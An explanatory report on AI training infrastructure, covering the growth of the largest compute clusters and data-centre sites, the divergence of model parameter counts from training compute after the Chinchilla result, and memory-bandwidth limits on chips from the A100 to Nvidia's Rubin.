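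This suggests that developers could usually have trained a larger model on the hardware they had. They also used that hardware to answer users' requests and to run preliminary experiments, which the calculation leaves out. But a factor of ten is probably too high as a general rule. The calculation assumes each cluster uses its fastest number format, which gives an H100 cluster twice the margin it would have with 16-bit numbers. The margin also varied between Meta's own models. Meta trained LLaMA on an eighth of its eventual A100 cluster, but its 405-billion-parameter model took two-thirds of a 24,576-GPU cluster, and no known cluster was larger in June 2024. By the same calculation, the 405-billion-parameter run needed about 16 exaflops. The cluster had three times that much in 8-bit arithmetic but only one and a half times in 16-bit.

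### The record in 2022 and 2023

Pilz and colleagues list the fastest known system for each June. Frontier, the US government machine at Oak Ridge, was first in both 2022 and 2023, at 14.4 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. A chart of the record alone would therefore show no growth between those dates. Annual rates calculated from the same list vary widely with the period:

| Period | Fastest system at the start and end | 16-bit exaflops | Growth factor per year |
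|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 – June 2021 | Summit, Sunway OceanLight | 3.5 to 6.0 | 1.3 |
| June 2020 – June 2022 | Summit, Frontier | 3.5 to 14.4 | 2.0 |
| June 2021 – June 2023 | Sunway OceanLight, Frontier | 6.0 to 14.4 | 1.6 |
| June 2022 – June 2024 | Frontier, Meta's 24,576-GPU cluster | 14.4 to 24.3 | 1.3 |
| June 2023 – March 2025 | Frontier, Colossus | 14.4 to 198 | 4.5 |

None of these periods matches the long-term trend of 2.5. A record changes only when someone finishes a larger machine, so it stays flat and then jumps. The regression uses more of the evidence, because a new system can affect it without being the world's largest.

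Companies were meanwhile building fast, from a lower starting point. In January 2022 Meta's old V100 cluster had a 16-bit peak of about 2.8 exaflops, and in November 2023 Microsoft's Eagle had about 14. That is a fivefold rise in 22 months, or 2.4 times a year, close to the long-term trend. Measured from the first phase of Meta's Research SuperCluster, at 1.9 exaflops, the growth is 3.0 times a year. If outside estimates of the GPT-4 system are right, however, a company cluster had already reached 7.8 exaflops during 2022, and Eagle was less than twice as large. With so few data points, the growth rate depends largely on which cluster is used as the starting point.

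Since Eagle alone roughly matched Frontier in 16-bit performance, the larger cluster around it may well have been ahead by the end of 2023.

The wait for H100s explains much of the delay. A company that wanted to pass Frontier with A100s would have needed about 46,000 of them, almost three times as many as in Meta's complete Research SuperCluster. With H100s it would have needed fewer than 15,000, but these became plentiful only gradually. Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 in 2023 and two million in 2024, and one analyst's production figures imply perhaps twice as many for 2024. H100s did not account for more than half of the dataset's total performance until July 2024. Orders placed during the 2023 boom therefore appear in the series mostly as clusters of 2024 and 2025.

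Secrecy could also have produced part of the flat stretch. Together, the 500,000 H100s of 2023 had the 16-bit performance of 34 Frontiers, so an unreported cluster with 3% of them would have set a new record. If the dataset's 10–20% share of world capacity stayed constant and the missing systems resembled the known ones, the trend line would be too low but its slope would be about right. A change in that share from year to year would distort the slope.

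China provides a rare check on this, because the market research firm IDC independently estimated the country's total 16-bit computing power. The computing power of the Chinese systems in the dataset grew by a factor of 1.2 in 2023 and 3.5 in 2024, while IDC's totals grew by factors of 1.6 and 1.7. Most of the apparent slowdown and jump came from changes in the dataset's coverage, which fell from 13% to 10% of IDC's total and then doubled to 20%. From 2020 to 2024, the two growth rates were nearly the same, at 1.9 and 1.8 times a year. These figures cover national totals rather than leading clusters, but the same kind of error could affect any short period in the dataset.

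The approximate start dates add more uncertainty. If the start date of either Meta's V100 cluster or Eagle moved by four months, the rate of 2.4 between them would become 2.1 or 2.9. The same shift would hardly matter in a comparison spanning six years.

### Two definitions of an H100-equivalent

The newer data give computing power in H100-equivalents, which Pilz and colleagues calculate in two ways. In their list of record systems, they divide a cluster's 16-bit performance by that of one H100. Elsewhere, they divide the cluster's performance at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit performance.

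The 16-bit and 8-bit definitions give the same results for clusters of A100s or H100s, because both chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Frontier's MI250X chips gain no speed from the shorter format, so the machine is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s by the 16-bit definition but only about 7,300 by the 8-bit one. The Chinese systems in the dataset total 110,000 H100-equivalents by the 8-bit definition and about 190,000 by the 16-bit one. The American total changes much less, from 850,000 to roughly 920,000.

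Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its newer database of data centres uses the 8-bit definition, without sparsity:

H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

### The largest sites since 2024

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis at about the start of that period. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, when it contained 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory. By late May 2026 the record for a single site was 760,000 H100-equivalents.

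SpaceXAI's second Memphis site then took a clear lead. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it had 556,000 H100-equivalents in April and 1,112,000 in June. In late November, Epoch AI estimated 1,475,000. The main steps in the record, with only capacity that was already in operation, are:

| Date | Site and owner | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
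| February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

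The trend that Epoch AI fitted in June gives about 1.4 million for late November, close to the newest figure. Faster chips contributed slightly more to the record's growth than the increase in their number. By June 2026 Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips, 2.2 times as many as Colossus 1 had in February 2025, and each Colossus 2 chip was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Most of these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI examines satellite images for cooling equipment, works out how much power the computers inside could use, and divides that by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to get the number of chips. It infers the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought. The figures for the two Colossus sites are firmer because their owner disclosed the chip types and numbers. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor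 of 1.3 of its estimate, and the date within three months, 80% of the time. It also ran 1,000 simulations that varied the data at random to reflect such errors, and the middle 90% gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

Planned capacity is even less certain. In the June data, Meta's Prometheus was projected to reach one million H100-equivalents by October 2026, but it had only 770,000 in late November. A site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to have 990,000 by mid-November but was not among the five largest, so it must have had fewer than 769,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached its planned one million on time. The June list showed no site far above 1.1 million before October 2027, but Colossus 2 exceeded that level by a third within months. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million in early 2027.

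### Whether growth has accelerated

Pilz and colleagues found that the 8-bit performance of leading company systems grew 3.17 times a year, with an interval of 2.78 to 3.61, in a series that starts in July 2021. The recent rate of 3.3 times a year is close to that, so there is little sign that the pace has changed. The older rate of 2.5 times a year is less comparable because it uses 16-bit performance and includes government machines, whereas companies own all the recent record sites and Epoch AI rates them by 8-bit performance.

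The number format affects the measured growth rate. From Frontier in June 2022 to Colossus 2 in late November 2026, the record grew by a factor of 2.8 a year by the 16-bit definition and 3.3 by the 8-bit one. Chips since the A100 generally run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the format makes little difference within the recent series, but it matters when a comparison includes older chips.

The new search methods also find sites that the older dataset missed. Its largest cluster in June 2024 was Meta's, with 24,576 H100s. The newer series starts two months later with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Google had built some of that capacity earlier, but the older dataset depended on public reports and missed most of Google's TPUs. Satellite images can show buildings that their owners have not announced. Joining the two series at that point would make clusters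 appear to have grown more than fivefold a year since June 2024. Coverage is still changing, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put it at 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

A site also doesn't always correspond to a single training cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are within 10 kilometres of each other, even when no network joins them. Pilz and colleagues required a single contiguous campus. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, so its 1.5 million H100-equivalents may never all work on the same model. A training run can also use more than one site, as the run for Google's Gemini 1.0 reportedly did.

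## Model size: why parameter counts and training compute parted

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, but their parameter counts have grown much more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion in 2024. That is a 2.3-fold increase, while training compute rose 120-fold. Parameter counts and compute began to diverge after a March 2022 paper showed that developers had been training their models on too little text. The cost of serving users and a move to sparse designs then widened the gap.

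### Disclosed sizes from GPT-3 to Llama 3

Until early 2022, most developers made their models larger without training them on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) listed five of the largest dense models of the time, four of which had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. One of the four, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text.

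| Model and developer | Announced | Parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
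| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 540 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| LLaMA, Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 22 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2, Meta | July 2023 | 70 | 2.0 | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B, Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1, Meta | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The parameter and token counts come from the developers, and the last column assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute 14% higher, at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

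Parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute these models took to train. Megatron-Turing NLG has 7.6 times as many parameters as Llama 2, but the two took almost the same compute. Falcon-180B has a third of PaLM's parameters and took 1.5 times its compute.

### The Chinchilla result

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between parameters and tokens. For the same budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. A model that is too small cannot capture all the patterns in the text, while one that is too large is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. The best size lies in between, where the model has the lowest loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

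Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had answered the question differently in 2020. They suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all their models and took the results for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, before the learning rate had come down. Those intermediate losses were higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length, and this bias helped make larger models look like a better use of compute. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

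DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. It then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

1. It trained each size of model for four different lengths, and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
2. It fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the losses formed a valley, and a fitted parabola gave the bottom.
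3. It fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited text. With compute C fixed at 6ND, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), which is the square root of compute if α and β are equal.

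The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, keeping their ratio nearly constant. The first method's projections are 20.2 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters, 1.5 trillion for 67 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one trillion. These ratios round to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

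To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores.

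Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable pair of large runs, so the rule for larger models is an extrapolation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the formula published for the third method described it poorly. The corrected fit was consistent with about 20 tokens per parameter, as the first two methods were. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a further check in which the result withstood sizeable perturbations.

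The figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the training text and the model design. Before training Llama 3, Meta estimated from its own experiments that its compute budget called for 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

### Compute grows with the square of model size

If the number of tokens is 20 times the number of parameters, the 6-FLOP rule becomes:

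training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N ≈ √(training compute ÷ 120)

A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore calls for only ten times as many parameters, along with ten times as much training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, it would have called for 29 times as many parameters.

The 90-day run on 16,000 A100s in the earlier example performs about 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives a model with about 360 billion parameters, trained on 7.2 trillion tokens. The model would be only twice the size of GPT-3 but would take about 50 times as much compute to train.

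The increase was small partly because developers were making a one-off correction for earlier models that had been too large for their compute budgets. By the same formula, the best model for GPT-3's training budget would have had 51 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG should have had about 85 billion parameters instead of 530 billion. After that correction, model sizes could have risen again with the square root of compute, but by then the companies had a reason to keep them small.

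### Smaller models trained for longer

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because it requires only the forward pass. A company with many users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

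If α and β in the loss formula are both 0.35, roughly their values in the replication, the penalties for size and text are equal at the best split. Halving the parameters then raises the size penalty by 27%, so the text penalty must fall by 27% to keep the loss the same, which requires 2.5 times as many tokens. With half the parameters and 2.5 times the tokens, training takes 1.25 times as much compute. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the smaller version would save enough compute in use to offset the extra training compute once it had processed about 2.1 trillion tokens for its users.

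Shrinking the model further soon takes much more compute. A model a quarter of the best size would need about 16 times as much text and four times the compute to perform as well. Below about a seventh of the best size, according to the formula, no amount of text could make up for the missing parameters.

Meta trained its smallest models on more and more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of 143 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, 286 for the Llama 2 model of the same size, and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Training that Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Meta could have trained a better, larger model with that compute, but it would have cost more to run.

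*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) attributes much of the change to the surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and that of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so training compute rose 7.5-fold with no change in size. Erdil also points to distillation, in which developers train a small model to match a larger one, and to reasoning models, which may produce ten tokens of working for every token the user sees. Both make small, fast models more attractive.

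### Total and active parameters

In the mixture-of-experts models introduced earlier, the alternative blocks are called experts, and a small component called a router selects among them. All tokens pass through the shared parts, which include the attention layers. With s shared parameters and E experts of e parameters each, of which the router selects k:

total parameters = s + E × e

active parameters = s + k × e

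Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model from the French company Mistral, uses two of its eight experts for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. The six unused experts account for the other 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared parts have about 1.7 billion. Mixtral needs as much memory as a dense model of 47 billion parameters, but only as much computation per token as one of 13 billion.

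GPT-4 may be the best-known example, though OpenAI has never confirmed its design. Patel and Wong described it as a mixture-of-experts model in 2023. Erdil put it at 1.8 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If all 1.8 trillion parameters were active, that compute would be enough for 1.9 trillion tokens, about one per parameter. OpenAI would have gone against the Chinchilla result, published a year before GPT-4's release. A sparse model with far fewer active parameters, trained on much more text, fits the two estimates better, but they are too uncertain to confirm this.

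### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

The largest published parameter counts now come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models are sparse and typically use 3% to 5% of their parameters for each token.

| Model and developer | Year | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Pretraining tokens, trillions | Pretraining compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
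| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Beam, Reflection | 2026 | 501 | 23 | 23.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral | 2026 | 1,000 | 49 | – | – |
| Ergo, Amazon | 2026 | 1,100 | 55 | – | – |

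The token counts come from the developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The compute figures leave out attention and all training after pretraining. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, but its pretraining took a quarter of the compute. It was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which is 21 per total parameter and 673 per active parameter. Neither ratio can be used to test the Chinchilla rule, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models.

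Moonshot AI's largest model grew from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in a year. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a design with 896 experts, of which 16 are active for each token. Active parameters grew slightly faster than the total, from 32 billion to 104 billion, so in this case the total did rise with the computation per token.

A parameter count also doesn't reflect training that a developer adds later. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The new model still has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks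 between its preview and the release of the weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the total parameters, active parameters, training tokens or training compute of their leading models. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first model for which OpenAI withheld the parameter count. The site also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience a month after GPT-4's release that this was "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models".

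 Altman expected OpenAI to improve its models in ways other than size. The largest open-weight models have nevertheless passed Erdil's estimate for GPT-4.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model from its speed and price. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil estimated from such figures that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, but nobody can check this forecast without the companies' parameter counts.

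Test scores cannot replace these figures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The two models may still differ in size. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of its newer V4.1-Flash performed on par with the base version of V4-Pro, although it activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes part of the gain to better training data.

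### From a parameter count to a cluster

Two models with a trillion parameters can need very different amounts of training compute. The example cluster of 16,000 A100s, at 40% utilisation, could pretrain Kimi K2, a sparse model of this size, in about 17 days. A dense model of the same size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and take almost two years on the same cluster. In practice, the sparse run would probably take somewhat longer, because tokens have to move between experts on different chips.

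Even the active parameter count does not determine the size of the cluster. The Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 chips of the same Blackwell generation. Mistral's model is about 1.5 times larger in both total and active parameters, but its cluster had nearly eight times as many chips. The amount of training text or the chips' utilisation could explain much of the difference.

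An outsider can estimate the missing token count from the active parameter count and the hardware. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 512 of them at 40% utilisation would perform 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 70 days. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so with 33 billion active parameters this is enough for about 14 trillion tokens.

The total parameter count sets a minimum size for the cluster, because the chips have to hold every parameter, including those that a given token skips. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times that much memory, but far less than a cluster of thousands of chips provides.

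## Memory: why faster chips can sit waiting for data

Memory limits a training cluster through its capacity and its bandwidth. Capacity sets the smallest number of chips that can hold a model, and bandwidth sets how fast each chip can fetch the numbers it has to multiply. Computer scientists have warned about bandwidth since at least 1990, because chip designers have found it much easier to speed up arithmetic than memory.

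### The long-run gap

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traced server hardware back to 1998. Peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by 1.6 and the bandwidth of connections between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and the connections 30 times.

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast memory on the chip and fetches the rest from main memory, so that one access in five is slow. If a slow access takes more than five processor cycles, main memory limits the speed and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

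Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a smaller gap among 47 accelerators used in machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Their 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, or by factors of 1.8 and 1.4 every two years. At these rates, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would rise almost fourfold in a decade, compared with 23-fold at Gholami and colleagues' rates.

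Number formats probably account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's trend is based on 32-bit arithmetic, but developers have moved to 16-bit numbers and to tensor cores, circuits built only for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that this change made accelerators about ten times faster, on top of the steady trend. On the trend alone, arithmetic speed rises 50-fold and memory bandwidth 9-fold from 2010 to 2023. With the tenfold gain included, arithmetic speed rises 500-fold, and the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth rises 56-fold.

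Gholami and colleagues' rates give a 60-fold rise in the ratio over the same 13 years. This is close to the 56-fold rise partly by luck, because their rates are higher for both arithmetic and memory. Both calculations slightly overstate the problem because they count bytes, and the same memory delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers per second as 32-bit ones. Counting numbers instead of bytes reduces the 56-fold rise to 28-fold.

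The trends also depend on which chips are included. Gholami and colleagues' series starts with a general-purpose processor and ends with AI accelerators, so it includes a one-off change in the kind of chip. Epoch AI also examined 1,948 GPUs, most of them not designed for machine learning, and found that their memory bandwidth doubled slightly faster, every 3.6 years. Arithmetic speed grew faster for the chips in leading clusters than for either group. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the 16-bit speed of these chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, doubling in less than 18 months.

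### From the A100 to the H100

The change of chip in 2022 and 2023 widened the gap again. The following table compares servers with eight A100s and eight H100s, at 16-bit precision without sparsity:

| | A100 node | H100 node | H100 ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 2,496 | 7,912 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 12.4 or 16.3 | 26.8 | 2.2 or 1.6 |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 320 or 640 | 640 | 2 or 1 |
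| Links inside the node, gigabytes per second per chip | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Network, gigabits per second per chip | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| Peak FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth | 201 or 153 | 295 | 1.5 or 1.9 |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia's specifications. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) gives 989 trillion FLOP/s and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for an H100.

Where the A100 has two figures, they are for two versions of the chip. The first had 40 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.56 terabytes per second, and the later one had 80 gigabytes and 2.04 terabytes per second. Both had the same arithmetic speed. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on the 80-gigabyte version, so the smaller bandwidth gain, a factor of 1.6, applies to its clusters.

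An H100 finishes a calculation 3.2 times as fast as an A100 when arithmetic limits the speed, but only 1.6 times as fast as the 80-gigabyte A100 when memory does. In the second case, some of the arithmetic speed the buyer paid for goes unused.

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's next two generations departed from the earlier pattern, at least for 16-bit numbers. The B200 became the main Blackwell chip of 2025, and Nvidia presented its successor, Rubin, in January 2026. In the autumn, Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second but left the arithmetic speed unchanged, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

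| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Memory, gigabytes | 16-bit FLOP per byte | 8-bit FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 5,000 | 8 | 192 | 281 | 625 |
| Rubin, January 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 22 | 288 | 182 | 795 |
| Rubin, revised | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 288 | 208 | 911 |

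The 8-bit speeds and memory figures for the B200 and the original Rubin come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and Rubin's 16-bit speed comes from Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. NVIDIA indirectly confirms both Rubin speeds by giving 160 exaflops at 16 bits and 700 at 8 bits for an installation of 40,000 chips.

From the H100 to the revised Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, more than 16-bit speed (4.0-fold) but much less than 8-bit speed (8.8-fold). Rubin therefore has more memory bandwidth per operation than the H100 when training with 16-bit numbers, but less when training with 8-bit numbers. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) found a similar spread when comparing Rubin with the GB300, a late Blackwell system. Arithmetic speed rose between 1.6-fold and fivefold, while memory bandwidth rose 2.74-fold, or about 2.4-fold after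 Nvidia's cut.

If bandwidth had grown at Epoch AI's long-run rate, it would have only doubled between the H100 and Rubin. Some of the extra growth comes from larger packages, since the B200 and Rubin each join two big pieces of silicon and have more stacks of memory than the H100. The larger packages inflate comparisons between chips, but not the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth.

### How much arithmetic each byte must support

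Because a chip can fetch data while it calculates, the slower activity determines the total time:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The core can stay busy only if the calculation performs enough operations on each byte it moves. Engineers call this number of operations per byte the arithmetic intensity, and the condition is:

arithmetic intensity ≥ peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth

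*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives figures for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. The chip can perform about 10^15 multiply-adds per second, each counted as two FLOP, and move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from memory. It therefore has to perform about 299 multiply-adds for each byte moved to avoid waiting for data.

Matrix multiplication can reach this level because it uses every number many times. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N multiply-adds. At one byte per number, the chip reads MK + KN bytes and writes MN bytes. Dividing the bytes by the multiply-adds turns the condition into:

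1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

If all three sides are equal, each has to be at least about 900. At that size, the arithmetic and the data transfer both take 0.73 microseconds. With sides of 450, the arithmetic takes an eighth as long, but the transfer still takes a quarter as long, so the core is idle half the time.

On an H100, the minimum side length is almost the same for 16-bit numbers as for 8-bit ones, because 16-bit numbers halve the arithmetic speed and double the bytes. On the revised Rubin, the sides have to be about 1,370 with 8-bit numbers but only about 625 with 16-bit ones.

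These are lower bounds because they assume that the chip reads each matrix from memory only once. In practice, its on-chip memory is too small to hold large matrices whole, so it has to read some numbers again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that similar limits apply between the different levels of memory inside the chip.

### Why training suffers less than text generation

In a language model, most matrix multiplications combine a fixed matrix of weights with a matrix that has one column for each token. During training, the chips process many tokens at once, so both matrices have long sides. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384. With a square weight matrix of that width, an H100 needs only about 310 tokens to stay busy. A full training sequence of 8,192 tokens provides 14 times the required arithmetic intensity. If eight chips each took a slice of the matrix, each would still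 have about five times the required intensity.

Generating text is different because the model must finish one token before starting the next. With a single user, the token matrix has one column, and the chip reads each weight from memory for only one multiply-add. At 8-bit precision, an H100 would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

The minimum time per token is then the size of the model divided by the memory bandwidth, as in Janapa Reddi's formula. A 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, which have a combined bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second. Reading the model takes 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. With 4-bit weights, the model would fit on one H100 and need about 10 milliseconds per token. Gholami and colleagues report that developers can reduce weights to 4 bits for text generation with little loss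 of accuracy.

Companies reduce the waste by generating text for many users together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. If the chip had to read only the weights, about 300 simultaneous users would be enough for the calculations to take as long as the reading. But it also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache. Each conversation needs its own record, so long conversations can keep memory the bottleneck even with many users.

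Gholami and colleagues' own measurements also concern generation. They ran three older language models on an Intel processor, with one input at a time. GPT-2, which generates text token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once, although the two have similar designs and need about the same number of FLOP. GPT-2 moved far more data through memory. The experiment clearly shows that the number of operations alone does not determine how long they take, but it is weak evidence about training. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for large batches or for reading a long prompt.

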